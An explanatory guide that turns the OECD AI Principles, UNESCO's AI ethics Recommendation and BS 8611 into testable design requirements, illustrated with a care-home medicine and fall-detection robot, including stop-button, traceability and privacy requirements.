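# Turning international AI and robot ethics principles into design requirements for autonomous agents

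## The OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation and BS 8611

An autonomous agent is a robot or software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Examples include a robot that takes medicines round a care home and a program that receives a request for a trip to Lisbon, then searches, compares and books without further instructions. Governments, international organisations and standards bodies have written many documents about how such systems ought to affect people, and three of these are a useful starting point for a designer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of 38 countries, has its AI Principles. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards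 body, publishes BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots.

The OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation and BS 8611 are adopted instruments that set out, mostly in general terms, what AI or robots should be like. An engineer who reads that AI developers should respect privacy still has to decide where a robot's camera points, what it records and who may see the images.

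### From a principle to a test

A principle is a general statement of value, such as respect for privacy, that does not by itself determine a design. A design requirement is a statement about a particular agent that a tester can find met or unmet. A rule is an instruction the agent follows while working, usually in the form "when this happens, do that". A test is a procedure that determines whether the agent meets a requirement.

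UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds a level above principles. It treats values, such as human dignity, as motivating ideals, and principles as more concrete statements that make those ideals usable in policy. Getting from policy to design requirements takes further steps, illustrated here by a hypothetical care-home robot that uses its camera to steer around furniture and spot residents who have fallen.

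| Level | Privacy, for a care-home robot with a camera |
|---|---|
| Principle | People who design and run AI systems should respect privacy. |
| Design requirement | The robot keeps no picture taken more than one second after it enters a bathroom, unless a fall alarm is active. |
| Rule | When the robot enters a bathroom, switch the camera off, unless a fall alarm is active. |
| Test | A tester sends the robot into bathrooms 200 times with no alarm active, in daylight and in the dark, and then searches its storage. A single picture from later than the first second is a failure. |

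The requirement applies to the finished robot, however the team builds it. The team could meet it without the rule by replacing the camera with a laser scanner that measures distances and takes no pictures. The rule is one way of meeting the requirement, and it works only if the robot has certain capabilities, meaning things it can sense, measure or do. This robot has to detect that it has crossed a bathroom threshold, and it has to receive a fall alarm from somewhere. If the robot detects falls only through its camera, switching the camera off in the bathroom prevents any alarm from starting there, so the "unless" clause is useless for anyone who falls after the robot has come in. The team needs a second source for the alarm, perhaps a pendant that residents wear. It also needs a separate safety requirement that the camera stays on during an alarm, because a robot whose camera never worked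 would still pass the privacy test.

Passing the test shows that the robot meets the requirement, but not that the requirement captures privacy. A resident who dislikes the camera following her round the lounge has a privacy complaint that a test of 200 bathroom visits does not address. Turning the principle into a requirement means judging what privacy involves in this building, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

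### Who adopted the three texts, and for whom

BS 8611 is the oldest of the three. BSI's catalogue record, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), lists the first edition as published on 30 April 2016 and withdrawn on 27 March 2023, when the second edition replaced it. The committee had kept collecting information about new types of robot and their ethical hazards, according to BSI's project page for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. The standard defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of harm to psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The revision was fairly modest, with updates to the main table of hazards and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks, plus editorial corrections and renumbering.

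More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to scope the OECD's AI Principles. Ministers on the OECD Council adopted the principles on 22 May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which has five principles for everyone who works with AI and five recommendations for governments. Forty-two countries signed up at the start (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019). The Council has since changed the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it replaced the definition of an AI system, and on 3 May 2024 it revised the principles after a five-year review found them still relevant but in need of clarification, partly because of generative AI.

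UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked for a text on AI ethics in November 2019 and adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2021. It is much longer than the OECD's text, with four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy action, including data policy, gender, culture and health.

The three bodies wrote for different readers. UNESCO addresses its Recommendation to states, both as users and makers of AI and as the authorities that write the law, and also offers ethical guidance to all "AI actors", public and private. The OECD recommends its principles to the governments that have adhered to them, and separately calls on all AI actors to put the principles into practice according to their roles. Neither organisation wrote chiefly for engineers, whereas BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) is meant for people who work directly with robots. It names designers,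 managers, operators and systems integrators, which are firms that combine robots and other equipment into a working installation.

UNESCO and the OECD also differ on who counts as an "AI actor". UNESCO includes anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life cycle, from research and financing to disassembly, and expressly includes end-users. The OECD limits the term to those who play an active role in the life cycle, such as organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI, and mentions users separately in its accountability principle. A resident who asks the care-home robot for a glass of water is therefore an AI actor under UNESCO's definition, but under the OECD's she is more naturally a stakeholder, someone whom the system affects. A team working out who has duties to whom should choose a definition early, because a duty assigned to "AI actors" could otherwise seem to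 apply to the person it is meant to protect.

### What force they have

None of the three documents legally binds a manufacturer on its own. The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind member countries, but for AI it chose a Recommendation. The OECD describes Recommendations as "a political commitment to the principles they contain", and expects adherents to do their best to implement them. Governments make this commitment, and it affects companies indirectly, when a government writes a principle into a statute, a regulator's guidance or a purchasing contract.

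The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the 2024 revision that does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official views, defends non-binding principles on the ground that governments can adapt them to national circumstances at a manageable pace. It foresees national regulations "that may be different but not conflicting". That outcome is not guaranteed, and the risk falls on manufacturers that sell the same robot in several countries, who may have to meet several different legal requirements based on one principle.

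UNESCO asks its member states to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislation or other measures they need. But much of the text is based on human rights treaties, which bind the states that have joined them regardless of the Recommendation's status. A designer should therefore not infer from the word "voluntary" that protecting the privacy of people captured by an agent's camera is optional.

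BS 8611 has the weakest formal status of the three documents but the most practical content for a design team. The trade site MachineBuilding.net's *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) summarises the foreword to the first edition. The committee described its text as guidance and recommendations, warned readers against quoting it as a specification or a code of practice, and ruled out claims of compliance. Unlike a specification, the 2016 edition set no requirements against which a product could be checked, so a manufacturer could truthfully say it had used the guide to look for ethical hazards but could not advertise a robot as "compliant with BS 8611".

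It is less certain that the same holds for the 2023 edition. BSI still calls the document a guide and describes its contents as guidance, and nothing suggests that it has become a specification, but BSI's public description does not mention compliance. It is prudent to assume that the old restriction stands, and to check the foreword of the 2023 edition before citing the standard in a brochure or tender. In either case, BS 8611 does not provide pass criteria, so the team has to write its own requirements and show that the robot meets them.

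### What counts as an AI system

Under the OECD's definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input what outputs to produce. An output might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. Several of these details date from November 2023, when the OECD Council added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI and stressed that input can come from machines as well as people. The point about machine input matters for an agent that takes its instructions from another program.

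UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it describes AI systems as able to "process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically including reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It explicitly mentions robots and their sensors and actuators (such as motors and grippers).

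BS 8611 covers robots whether or not they use AI, so the three texts only partly overlap in scope. A simple cleaning robot that reverses whenever its bumper touches a wall infers very little and probably falls outside the OECD definition. It also fits poorly with UNESCO's description, which calls for a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks. But it can still frighten someone or trip them up, and BS 8611 applies. The program that books the trip to Lisbon is the reverse case. It easily fits the OECD and UNESCO descriptions, but the committee behind the 2016 edition of BS 8611 acknowledged that it had not addressed "non-embodied autonomous systems", and BSI still describes the scope of the 2023 edition in terms of robots. The care-home robot with a camera comes under all three texts.

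Autonomous agents are a narrower class than AI systems. A program that only labels photographs, for example, infers outputs but does not pursue a goal through its own actions. The OECD has so far fitted agents into its existing definition of an AI system. Its working paper of February 2026, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, collects the most common features in other definitions of AI agents and maps them to the elements of that definition. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance, so a team that has worked out whether its product fits the definition has probably also done some of its legal analysis.

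The three bodies also differ in their use of the word "ethics". UNESCO and BSI put it in the titles of their documents. *Evolving with innovation* explains that the OECD preferred terms such as fairness and transparency because ethics depends on values that vary between cultures. This difference is smaller for a design team than it looks, because "fairness" needs about as much work as "ethics" before anyone can test for it.

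### Which versions are current in late 2026

A team should work from the 2024 text of the OECD principles, the 2021 text of the UNESCO Recommendation and the 2023 edition of BS 8611. The first two are free to read, but BS 8611 is not. Standards New Zealand's catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), lists the 30-page second edition as current, at NZ$516.38 before tax for a single-user PDF.

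None of the three appears to be under revision. The OECD Council has asked for its next report on the principles by May 2029, within five years of the last revision. In its June 2026 submission to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the OECD (2026) presented the principles as the settled basis of its work and concentrated on tools for carrying them out, including a catalogue of more than 1,000 methods and practices for making AI more trustworthy. UNESCO has also turned to implementation. Its deputy director-general, Asa Regner, opened a forum in Riyadh in September 2026 on turning ethical principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

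In its report to Council, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents to its principles as of December 2023, made up of all 38 members and eight other countries. Its May 2024 press release gave 47, which included the European Union (OECD, 2024). Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, bringing the total to 48. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of adherents from outside the OECD's membership at ten, which matches the eight countries plus the European Union and Saudi Arabia. The OECD's overview page still showed 47 in January 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it.

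### The order of the work

The team first reads the OECD and UNESCO documents and picks out the passages that bear on a product, since much of the text concerns governments. It then uses BS 8611 to help assess hazards, asking what harm this robot could do to these residents in this building. The requirements from these two steps overlap and sometimes conflict, as when privacy in the bathroom conflicts with a quick response to a fall. The team reconciles them before setting measurable criteria, such as the one-second limit on the camera, which it takes from technical standards and law where it can.

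The team writes the rules after the criteria, because the criteria define what the rules must achieve. It checks the rules for gaps and contradictions, builds them into the agent, and finally judges whether the agent meets the principles as well as passing its tests. If the agent falls short of the principles, the team returns to an earlier step. For example, if residents start hanging towels over the camera in the lounge, the privacy requirement was too narrow, and the team needs to revise it because testing the agent on another 200 trips to the bathroom would not fix the problem.

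## Finding the design obligations in the OECD and UNESCO texts

The OECD and UNESCO texts mix passages that apply to a care-home robot with others that assign tasks to governments, such as funding research, retraining workers and agreeing on international standards. Some of the most specific passages for a robot designer are in a chapter on health policy, where few engineers would look.

### Four questions for each clause

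The team can ask of each clause who must act, on what, under what condition and with what qualifier. A qualifier is a phrase such as "as appropriate" that leaves part of the duty to the reader's judgement. The team uses the answers to write a candidate requirement, a first draft of a design requirement that they may later sharpen, merge with another or drop.

Clause 1.2(b) of the OECD principles requires AI actors to provide "mechanisms and safeguards", such as a capacity for human agency and oversight. Human oversight is the ability of people to supervise an agent, intervene in what it does and answer for it. The clause has no triggering condition, but it singles out risks from use outside the intended purpose, intentional misuse and unintentional misuse. The safeguards should suit the context and match the state of the art.

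In the care home, a manager who watches the robot's camera feed to time the carers' breaks is using the robot outside its intended purpose. A visitor who tries to force the medicine drawer is misusing it on purpose, and a resident who leans on the robot like a walking frame is misusing it without meaning to. These cases yield three candidate requirements. The robot shows live video only while a fall alarm is active. The drawer opens only for a carer's badge. When someone leans on the robot, it brakes and stays upright.

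The team should keep the clause number and the four answers next to each requirement. Otherwise, an engineer who proposes lighter brakes two years later to save weight may not know that the heavy ones are there for residents who lean on the robot.

It is hard to tell who must act, because the OECD principles refer to different groups. Principle 1.1 refers to "stakeholders", a group that includes the residents, while Principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 refer to AI actors. Principle 1.4 states that systems "should be" robust and mechanisms "should be in place", without specifying who must act. The OECD's general call on all AI actors covers this principle too, but it leaves the team to decide how to divide the duty. For example, the manufacturer fits a stop button, and the care home trains the staff and makes sure that someone on the night shift knows where it is.

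UNESCO mostly writes "should", but it says that the use of AI "must not violate or abuse human rights". The stronger verb does not make the Recommendation binding, but it is a fair sign of what the drafters were unwilling to compromise on. A sensible approach is to treat the "must" passages as fixed limits and the "should" passages as duties a team can weigh, giving reasons.

### Government clauses that reach into the product

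A designer can set aside nearly all of the second half of the OECD text. Its recommendations 2.1 to 2.5 cover research investment, shared data and computing infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. Under 2.3, however, governments should consider controlled environments for testing AI systems, and a small manufacturer might apply for a place in one.

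Sorting by addressee works less well for UNESCO. Under paragraph 35, Member States should make it possible to attribute responsibility for every stage of a system's life cycle to a person or an existing legal entity. A liability law will not help much with this if the robot keeps no record of who changed its settings. A better test is whether a government could follow a paragraph's recommendation even if the product were badly designed. A government could set up the fund for girls' science education suggested in paragraph 88 regardless of the robot's design, but it could not satisfy paragraph 35 if the robot were badly designed. Paragraph 35 therefore contains a design obligation, even though UNESCO addressed it to states.

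UNESCO's policy chapters also contain a few duties that explicitly name companies. Under paragraph 51, AI actors should broadly test systems that pose potential risks to human rights before releasing them, in real-world conditions if necessary. This is a reason to hold a supervised trial of the care-home robot in a working home, since a test in a mock corridor at the factory would not involve residents. Under paragraph 84, businesses should assess environmental impact over the whole life cycle, including energy use and the extraction of raw materials.

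### The OECD's five principles

The table applies the four questions to the clauses that create design obligations for the care-home robot. It omits 1.2(b), discussed above, and 1.4(b), worked through at the end. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Who must do what | Qualifier | Candidate requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Stakeholders pursue good outcomes for people and the planet | None, but the outcomes are only examples | The robot uses less than 1 kWh of electricity on a normal day. |
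| 1.2(a) | AI actors respect rights and values, including equality, dignity and autonomy | None | The fall detector misses at most 2% of falls among wheelchair users, and at most 2% among residents who walk. |
| 1.3(ii) | AI actors make people aware that they are dealing with AI, including at work | Suited to context and state of the art | The robot announces itself in speech and on its screen before it enters a bedroom. |
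| 1.3(iii) | AI actors explain in plain language what led to an output | The same, plus "where feasible and useful" | For each missed delivery, the robot shows the reason in one sentence. |
| 1.3(iv) | AI actors give people whom an output harms the information to challenge it | Suited to context and state of the art | Every fall report carries its time, its basis and the name of a person who can correct it. |
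| 1.4(a) | Systems work properly in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and adverse conditions | No "unreasonable" risks | The robot stops short of a person lying on the floor, in daylight and in the dark. |
| 1.5(b) | AI actors ensure traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | Suited to context and state of the art | The home can retrieve the software version and settings behind any alarm of the past year. |
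| 1.5(c) | AI actors manage risk in every phase, continuously | Depends on role, context and ability to act | Carers can report a near miss from the robot's screen in under a minute. |

The first row is the weakest. Principle 1.1 is more about a system's purpose than its behaviour, and an electricity limit covers only a small part of the principle. It is more useful at the start of the project, when the team can still ask whether the robot will give carers more time with residents or give the owner a reason to employ fewer carers.

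Clause 1.3(i), which the table leaves out, concerns general understanding of a system, including its limitations. If the robot cannot detect falls in a bathroom because its camera is off there, that limitation has to appear in the leaflet for families, preferably near the front. The phrase "including in the workplace" in 1.3(ii) extends the audience beyond residents to agency nurses and cleaners who never attended the demonstration.

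Traceability, in 1.5(b), means records good enough to reconstruct how an output or action came about. The OECD lists "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle" among the things to trace, but doesn't specify whether these are decisions by the system or by the people who built it. In practice, the records need to cover both, because their stated purpose is to let people analyse the outputs and answer inquiries. If the robot failed to raise an alarm in June because an engineer had made the detector less sensitive in March, an investigator needs a record of both the failure and the engineer's change.

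1.5(c) calls for risk management in every phase of the life cycle, which the OECD defines as running from planning to retirement, so a single risk assessment before the first sale is not enough. The OECD also says that suppliers, users and others should co-operate as appropriate. For example, the carers know that the robot startles people at one particular corner, which the manufacturer may not know.

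### What the qualifiers leave open

A qualifier leaves someone to decide how far a duty applies, and its position in the sentence determines which duty it loosens. In clause 1.3, "where feasible and useful" applies only to the explanation in item (iii), not to item (iv), the information people need to challenge an output. Suppose the fall detector is a neural network that its own designers cannot explain in plain language. The team may have grounds to offer a less detailed explanation, but it still owes a resident's daughter enough information to dispute a false report that her mother fell.

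"Feasible" and "useful" are also separate tests, since a printout of every sensor reading from the past hour would be feasible but wouldn't help the daughter. The OECD says the explanation is meant to enable those affected to understand the output, so the team should judge usefulness from her point of view. The team would learn more from trying a few draft explanations on families than from a debate among engineers.

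The standard set by the phrase "consistent with the state of the art" changes as technology improves, so a requirement that rests on it needs a review date. A detector that was good when the team chose it may be poor by the time the home buys its third robot.

"As appropriate" is the loosest qualifier. On the most permissive reading of 1.4(b), a team that judges an override inappropriate need not provide one. That might be reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is very hard to defend for a 60-kilogram machine among people who cannot step aside quickly. The remedy is for the team to write down its judgement and the reason for it, because a reviewer or regulator cannot examine or dispute a judgement made only by leaving a clause out.

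The OECD commentary *Evolving with innovation* presents the vocabulary of the principles as a commitment to "actionable, clear standards". That may be a fair description for a government drafting a law, but it is overstated for an engineer, because 1.4(b) has no named actor, no time limit and two undefined thresholds, "undue harm" and "undesired behaviour". The same looseness lets one text cover a robot, a photograph sorter and a credit-scoring system. A version precise enough to build from would fit only one of them.

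### What the 2024 revision changed

Several of the clauses most useful to a designer owe their present form to the revision of May 2024. According to the OECD's own list of changes, the revision

- addressed uses outside the intended purpose, and intentional and unintentional misuse
- spelled out the information that AI actors should provide for transparency
- dealt with overriding, repairing and safely decommissioning systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways
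- elaborated the text on traceability and risk management and moved it to the accountability principle
- emphasised responsible business conduct, in co-operation with suppliers and users
- responded to misinformation and disinformation, which generative AI had made more pressing
- introduced an explicit reference to environmental sustainability.

The OECD also called on jurisdictions to make their AI policies work together, which is a matter for governments. Information integrity, in 1.4(c), matters a good deal for an agent that writes messages or summarises the news but has little bearing on a robot that delivers tablets.

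A company that drew up its checklist between 2019 and early 2024 should compare it with the current OECD text. The checklist may have no entry for override or misuse, and its clause numbers may no longer match.

### UNESCO's principles

UNESCO's Recommendation starts earlier than most design projects do, with the decision to use AI at all. Under paragraph 26, the people responsible should justify that decision and their choice of method. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect the Recommendation's foundational values and rest on rigorous science. Paragraph 25 adds that nothing in the life cycle shall go beyond what is necessary for that aim. If the aim is to learn quickly that a resident has fallen, a pressure mat beside the bed might do it without a camera. The candidate requirement is that, before work on the camera begins, the team's design file contains a comparison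 with at least one method that takes no pictures.

Paragraph 26 also states that "final human determination should apply" where a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. This is easy to follow for medicines, because the robot carries the tablets and a nurse decides who gets what. It is harder for falls. If the detector classifies a shape on the carpet as a dropped blanket and raises no alarm, that could be a matter of life and death, yet nobody can review every such classification. A workable reading is to let the robot raise an alarm by itself but never cancel one, so that only a carer can decide to do nothing about a suspected fall. No rule about human decisions can cover falls that the robot never suspects, so the team has to treat those as a hazard and limit their number.

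In paragraph 36, UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes hand control to a system because it works better, but says that the decision to do so remains theirs, covers limited contexts, and does not transfer ultimate responsibility. It adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI. A requirement based on this could be that the robot performs without confirmation only the tasks on a list approved by a named manager, who can remove any of them at any time.

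Under paragraph 38, people should know when a decision rests on AI and be able to ask for an explanation. Where their rights and freedoms are at stake, they should also be able to put their case to a designated staff member who can correct the decision. Under paragraph 40, a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision, without anyone having to ask, unless its effect on the user is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. The robot's choice of corridor needs no explanation, but if its fall reports lead the home to move a resident to a secure ward, the reasons should come with the decision. The team can turn this into a requirement by listing the robot's outputs and marking those that feed into lasting decisions about a person.

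Paragraph 43 calls for both "technical and institutional designs" to make a system auditable and traceable. A log meets the technical part, but the institutional part requires a person with the right, the time and the software to read it. A candidate requirement is therefore that the home's auditor can export the log in a readable format without the manufacturer's help. The paragraph also mentions protection for whistle-blowers, which is the employer's responsibility.

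Under paragraph 57, public authorities should openly assess whether adopting AI is appropriate and then which method to use, and should prohibit any use that would violate human rights obligations. A manufacturer that sells to municipal care homes can expect these questions from its customers and will answer them better if it has kept a record of the comparison with the pressure mat.

The principles will conflict, as UNESCO acknowledges in paragraph 11. It calls for each conflict to be assessed in context and for any limit on a human right to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The team can use these conditions to record its own compromises. If the camera comes on in the bathroom during a fall alarm, the record should include the legal ground, the reason a pendant and a carer's visit would not be enough, and when the camera will be turned off.

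### The paragraphs on robots and legal personality

UNESCO's passages on human-robot interaction are in paragraphs 125 to 129, under health and social well-being, rather than among its ten principles, so a team that works from a summary of the principles will miss them. UNESCO asks for particular attention to companion robots and to robots used in the care of older people and people with disabilities. It also warns against using AI to manipulate people's cognitive biases. A care robot that plays a sad tune when a resident declines her medication would be an example.

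Under paragraph 127, states should ensure that users can easily tell a living being from an AI system that imitates one, can "effectively refuse such interaction" and can ask for a human instead. Only the product can provide the first two. In a home where many residents have dementia, a refusal that depends on finding a menu is not effective. A possible requirement is that when a resident says no or pushes the robot away, it withdraws at least two metres within five seconds and tells a carer that the medicine is undelivered. Telling the carer is essential because a resident who refuses the robot has not necessarily refused the medicine.

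Paragraph 128 covers anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as if they had minds or feelings, including in the language people use about them. The team controls part of that language because it writes the robot's lines. "It is time for your tablets" gives the resident the information she needs, while "I was worried about you" falsely suggests to her that the robot has feelings.

In paragraph 68, in a chapter on governance, UNESCO says states should keep ultimate responsibility with natural or legal persons (people and organisations) and not give AI systems legal personality. Engineers can't grant legal personality, but they could build a log that traces an action back only to a "robot decision". A design requirement to prevent this would make each log entry for an unprompted action identify the approved task it belonged to and the manager who approved that task.

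### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire for checking a particular AI system against the Recommendation. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI systems, but developers can also use it. A buyer may send parts of it to bidders, score their replies and write the results into the contract, so a manufacturer may first see it attached to a tender. The team should start it in the design phase and return to it during procurement and at regular intervals after deployment.

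The first half consists of scoping questions. The team describes the system, its users and how much choice those users have, such as whether they can opt out of its output, correct it or reverse it. UNESCO took this part from an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. The team then screens for proportionality by answering whether it considered simpler algorithms and options without an algorithm, and whether somebody else could adapt the system for mass surveillance. The remaining scoping questions cover who has the final say in the project and which groups the team will consult. One concerns who has the least power to influence the tool's development, which in a care home probably means the residents with dementia.

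The second half covers UNESCO's principles in seven groups, from safety and security to awareness and literacy. Each group opens with questions about safeguards. Under human oversight, the team states whether people can override the system's decisions, who has the authority to do so, what biases those people might bring, and whether staff might come to rely on the system too much. Under transparency and accountability, the team states whether the system can make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to criticise, modify or override. It also states whether an audit trail records every decision, and how quickly the organisation can revoke a person's access, including the power to override.

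Tables of possible impacts follow the questions. For each harm the team rates four things:

- its gravity, from moderate or minor up to catastrophic
- its scope, meaning who suffers it and for how long
- how far anyone could remedy it
- how likely it is.

The team then describes its countermeasures and identifies the extreme cases that would warrant stopping the system immediately. This last entry may be the most valuable in the document for a designer, because each extreme case is a candidate stop condition. If the team writes "the robot moves while a resident's hand is in the drawer", it has found a requirement that no clause of the Recommendation states directly.

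The questions do not set thresholds. A team can truthfully answer that people can override the robot whether it stops in half a second or half a minute, so the tool is good for finding missing safeguards but much less useful for finding weak ones.

Evidence about the use of UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is limited. *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study from Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes pilots that UNESCO ran with GobLab UAI, a Chilean university's public innovation laboratory. The city of Bogotá assessed Chatico, its chatbot for residents. Five Peruvian public bodies assessed systems for agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. In Paraguay, the firm Excelsis tried the method on a generative AI chatbot for company data. Teams typically needed one or two working sessions of about half a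 day each.

In Bogotá, the exercise raised questions about how citizens' data was handled and whether the governance around the chatbot was sufficient. In Paraguay, it exposed gaps between the assessment and national regulation. Participants said it started conversations about responsible AI that their organisations had not been having, and several called the experience transformative. They wanted an interactive online version, modules they could choose from, plainer language, and added environmental and social indicators. UNESCO says it is using these suggestions to revise the tool.

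These are participants' impressions, and Apolitical, which wrote its account with AI assistance, notes that the published record does not detail what the institutions changed afterwards. Apolitical mentions no robots among the systems, so the pilots offer little evidence on how well the questions identify physical dangers. Others have used parts of the tool without running all of it. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which sets out an audit method for AI projects, draws on it because UNESCO's principles overlap heavily with questions of sustainability and the public interest.

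### From clause 1.4(b) to a stop requirement

Under clause 1.4(b) of the OECD principles, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. An override is a human action that stops or replaces what the agent is doing. Suppose the robot carries medicines along the corridors of the care home at up to 0.8 metres per second, a slow walking pace. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

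The clause names no actor, so the team assigns the stop mechanism to the manufacturer and the training to the home. It has already decided that an override is appropriate for a heavy machine among frail people. The condition for using the override is met as soon as a system "risks" harm, so the stop has to work before any harm occurs. "Undesired behaviour" also meets the condition, even if it is harmless, as when a robot circles endlessly outside the dining room. The robot cannot reliably judge whether its own behaviour is undesired, and a carer should not have to prove that it is. The team therefore drops the condition from the mechanism, and the robot stops whenever someone presses the button.

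The requirement "Staff can stop the robot" needs a time limit, because a robot that rolled on for ten metres would otherwise meet it. The limit should come from the distance the robot may safely travel after staff press stop. If the electronics take 0.2 seconds to react, a robot at its full speed of 0.8 metres per second covers 0.16 metres in that time. If it then brakes evenly to a stop over 0.8 seconds, its average speed is 0.4 metres per second and it covers another 0.32 metres. It therefore travels 0.48 metres in one second, so one second is the limit if the team judges half a metre acceptable in these corridors. Harder braking would shorten the distance but might tip the robot over.

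Stopping is not always safe, because the robot could roll on a ramp or block an evacuation through a fire door. Once stopped, it therefore needs brakes that hold and a way for one carer to release them and push it aside. The medicine drawer has to stay locked throughout, because otherwise someone could open it by triggering an emergency stop.

The log entry comes from the traceability clause, 1.5(b), not from 1.4(b). The OECD's instruction to consider the principles as a whole supports joining the two clauses. The complete requirement might read as follows:

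> When any person presses the stop button on the robot, or a carer presses stop on the handset, the robot comes to a standstill within 1.0 second, at any speed up to 0.8 m/s and with any load up to 20 kg. It then holds its position on slopes up to 5 degrees, keeps the medicine drawer locked and stays still until a carer restarts it. One carer can release the brakes and push it clear of a doorway within 30 seconds. Within 5 seconds of the press, the robot logs the time, the button or handset used, its position and speed, how long it took to stop and the task it was performing.

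The entry deliberately identifies the handset rather than the carer. Naming the carer would make it easier to learn why they stopped the robot, but it might also make a nervous new employee hesitate to press the button.

A tester could try three speeds, with and without a full load, using the button and then the handset, five times each, for a total of 60 stops (3 × 2 × 2 × 5). She should time them with an external camera and compare her times with the robot's log, because the log is also under test. Sixty successes would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a robot that failed to stop on one press in twenty would still have about a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The team therefore also needs evidence about the reliability of the button, the radio link and the brakes. Separate tests cover the ramp, the locked drawer and the doorway.

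The stop covers only one of the three actions in the clause. The OECD joined them with "and/or", which would allow a team to choose, but if nobody can repair the robot, it will eventually return to the corridor with the same fault. For repair, the team might require that after two stops for the same fault in one day, the robot does not restart until a technician has cleared it. For decommissioning, it might require that a technician can erase the robot's images and maps and revoke its network access in one visit, after copying any records the home must keep.

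## Assessing ethical hazards with BS 8611

The stop button and the locked drawer came from specific clauses, but some harms aren't covered by any clause. For example, a resident who used to walk to the lounge for her tablets may stop walking once a robot brings them to her chair, and nothing in the OECD or UNESCO texts would alert a designer to this problem. Designers can use BS 8611 to find it because the assessment starts from the robot and the people around it.

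BSI's committee based ethical risk assessment on the procedure safety engineers already use for machinery and medical devices, and BS 8611 refers to the safety standards for both (ISO 12100 and ISO 14971). A team identifies hazards, now including ethical ones, judges the risk each one poses, and decides how to reduce it. MachineBuilding.net's clause-by-clause summary, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, explains how this works in the first edition.

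### Harm, hazard and risk

The method uses three definitions, which *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) quotes from the 2023 edition of BS 8611. Ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

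The robot's camera in the care home's lounge is a hazard. If a resident stops confiding in her friends because she thinks someone is watching, that is a harm. The risk depends partly on how many hours a day the robot spends in the lounge.

BS 8611's definition of risk is slightly awkward because it attaches severity to the exposure, whereas machine-safety standards combine the probability of a harm with its severity. A team that follows the wording literally could give momentary embarrassment and lasting depression the same score if they were equally probable. It is safer to record the likelihood and severity of each harm separately, as UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment does.

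Physical dangers also count as ethical hazards, since most of them can cause fear and stress. Harm that people only perceive counts too, and the 2016 edition calls for assessing it. For example, if the team replaces the camera with a laser scanner that takes no pictures but has a dark, round window that looks like a lens, residents may feel just as watched. The scanner would still pass the privacy test, so the team needs to ask residents whether they feel watched.

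### The table of hazards

The core of the standard is a table of ethical hazards. Alan Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, counts 20 distinct hazards in the first edition, grouped as societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include loss of trust, deception, infringements of privacy and confidentiality, addiction and loss of employment. When the standard came out, The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) also highlighted self-learning systems that exceed their remit. BSI's announcement, *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, named dehumanisation and over-dependence on robots.

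Each row has five columns. The first row below paraphrases one from the 2016 edition, and the second is an example for the care-home robot.

| Ethical hazard | Ethical risk | Mitigation | Comment | Verification or validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot trusts a person it should not | Someone controls the robot badly or with ill intent | A "model of appropriate human control" | The robot should be able to bring its other tasks to a safe state | Verification of the software; advice from experts |
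| The robot brings tablets to residents who could walk to fetch them | Residents lose mobility, and the company they had on the way | The robot meets residents who can walk in the lounge | A resident who feels unwell can ask for delivery to her room | User validation; guidance from a physiotherapist |

The first row concerns a robot that obeys the wrong person, such as a visitor who tells it to open the medicine drawer. A "model of appropriate human control" would presumably specify who may give which orders. The comment covers what happens to the robot's other work. For example, if the robot interrupts a delivery because it doubts an order, it should not block a fire exit.

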